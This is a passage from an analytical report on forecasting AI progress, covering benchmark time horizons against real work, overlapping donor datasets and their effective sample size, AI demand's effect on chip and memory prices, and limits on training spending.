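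Extrapolations from benchmark scores disagree more seriously with data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half, because a 33-fold increase takes about five doublings of 3.6 months each. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, so the lag may be getting longer. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the benchmark horizons are estimates.

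METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A forecaster who needs a figure for one occupation should therefore measure a horizon on that occupation's tasks.

Without donors, a forecast can only extend the trend from its own past data. METR does not fit an S-curve to the trend because there is no sign of a slowdown and early data are not enough to locate the ceiling. These are sound reasons not to estimate a ceiling yet, but they aren't evidence that the growth will continue.

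### Donors that share a source

Adding more datasets to a pool may not add much information, because compilers often reuse the same figures.

| Original data | Where the figures reappear |
|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn's national histories | CHAT, its 2022 update, Our World in Data's household series, Wagenvoort's sample |
| Boston Consulting Group's 1972 book on chemical costs | Performance Curve Database, Farmer and Lafond's series, Our World in Data's cost series |
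| World Bank statistics | CHAT's cell phone series, the 2022 update |

Agreement between two of these collections may therefore provide no additional evidence. The *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* includes a file listing the sources for each technology, which is the natural place to start looking for overlaps.

Series from different sources can still be related. DRAM chips and transistors are among the four longest series in the Performance Curve Database, and a DRAM chip consists largely of transistors. Nagy and colleagues expect many independent datasets to make biases random across the database instead of systematic. That reasoning fails for the dozens of chemical series that come from a single book, because they are not independent.

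A standard formula shows how much such relationships matter. If $n$ series are equally variable and the average correlation between pairs is $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent series. For the 39 chemicals that Farmer and Lafond tested, a correlation of just 0.2 would give an effective number of 4.5. Adding more chemicals with the same correlation could never raise it above five.

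Dependence between donors makes a forecast look more certain than it is, but does not bias it in a particular direction. It also undermines the most obvious test of a donor pool, forecasting each donor from the others. If a forecaster tests the method on HATCH's series for the third dose of a vaccine and leaves the first dose in the pool, the forecast will probably be excellent, but AI has no donor so closely related to it. The remedy is to group related donors and leave out the whole group in each test.

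Greene and colleagues also treat technologies as independent, although they note that one technology's growth may affect another's. For example, cars needed roads, and home internet access needed computers. A composite that gives weight to both technologies in such a pair counts one wave of adoption twice.

### Chips and electricity

AI has relationships of this kind with some of its donors. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million American homes. Demand on this scale can affect the prices of both chips and electricity.

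Memory is the clearest case because DRAM is one of the few donors that became cheaper quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory, a stacked form of DRAM, accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. A DRAM price series that runs to 2026 would partly reflect competition among AI companies for memory.

AI demand could bias the composite in either direction. Scarcity raises chip prices, which makes the donors seem to improve more slowly and lowers the composite. Over a longer period, AI revenue funds better chips, which makes the donors improve faster. Epoch AI's figures on AI chips reflect both effects. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but performs roughly 200 times as well, so performance per dollar has risen about 37-fold. If the GB300 dates from 2025, that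 is an annual log rate of about 0.4, close to the long-run average for computing. But most of the money spent on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, which charges a relatively high margin, so the rate depends on AI demand as well as on engineering.

The simplest remedy is to end each affected series before AI demand became important. Our World in Data's cost series stop in 2013 and Roodman's electricity series stops in 1973, so they avoid the problem unless a forecaster extends them with later data.

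### Cost, adoption and investment

The California study could match states on covariates, meaning measures other than the outcome, such as income. Covariates help the method choose donors whose resemblance to the target isn't a coincidence, but the technology collections have few of them. HATCH uses only one measure per technology, so a series on market share comes without matching series on price or output. The Performance Curve Database pairs cost with production but leaves out investment and the number of users.

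HATCH records fixed characteristics of technologies and countries, but many values are missing. The table shows the share of the 1,750 analysed series that lack each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Share of series without a value |
|---|---|
| Year of first commercialisation | 19% |
| Material use | 27% |
| Lifetime | 29% |
| Unit cost and size | 33% |
| National research spending | 55% |
| Public attitudes to technology | 77% |

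Requiring complete data would remove much of the pool and bias what remains toward rich countries and recent decades, which have better statistics. The characteristics also stay constant over time. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how changes in a technology's cost affected its spread, which is what a forecaster of AI would most like to know.

Investment may be the most damaging omission. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the largest AI models is growing 3.5-fold a year and expects the trend to continue through 2030. By then, the equivalent of today's $1 billion training run would cost $150 billion. After another six years at that rate, it would cost about $280 trillion, more than the world's annual output. Spending growth therefore has to slow before a ten-year forecast ends.

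A composite matched only on AI's early growth will overestimate later growth if AI's early growth depended on spending that cannot keep rising and the donors' growth did not. Epoch AI expects the combined capital spending of five large technology companies to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

Combining datasets could help for a few technologies. Solar and wind power, for example, have adoption series in HATCH and cost series in the Performance Curve Database, and a researcher could add investment figures from company and government records. That would produce too few donors for reliable weights, but a forecaster could still check how adoption of those technologies changed when investment slowed.
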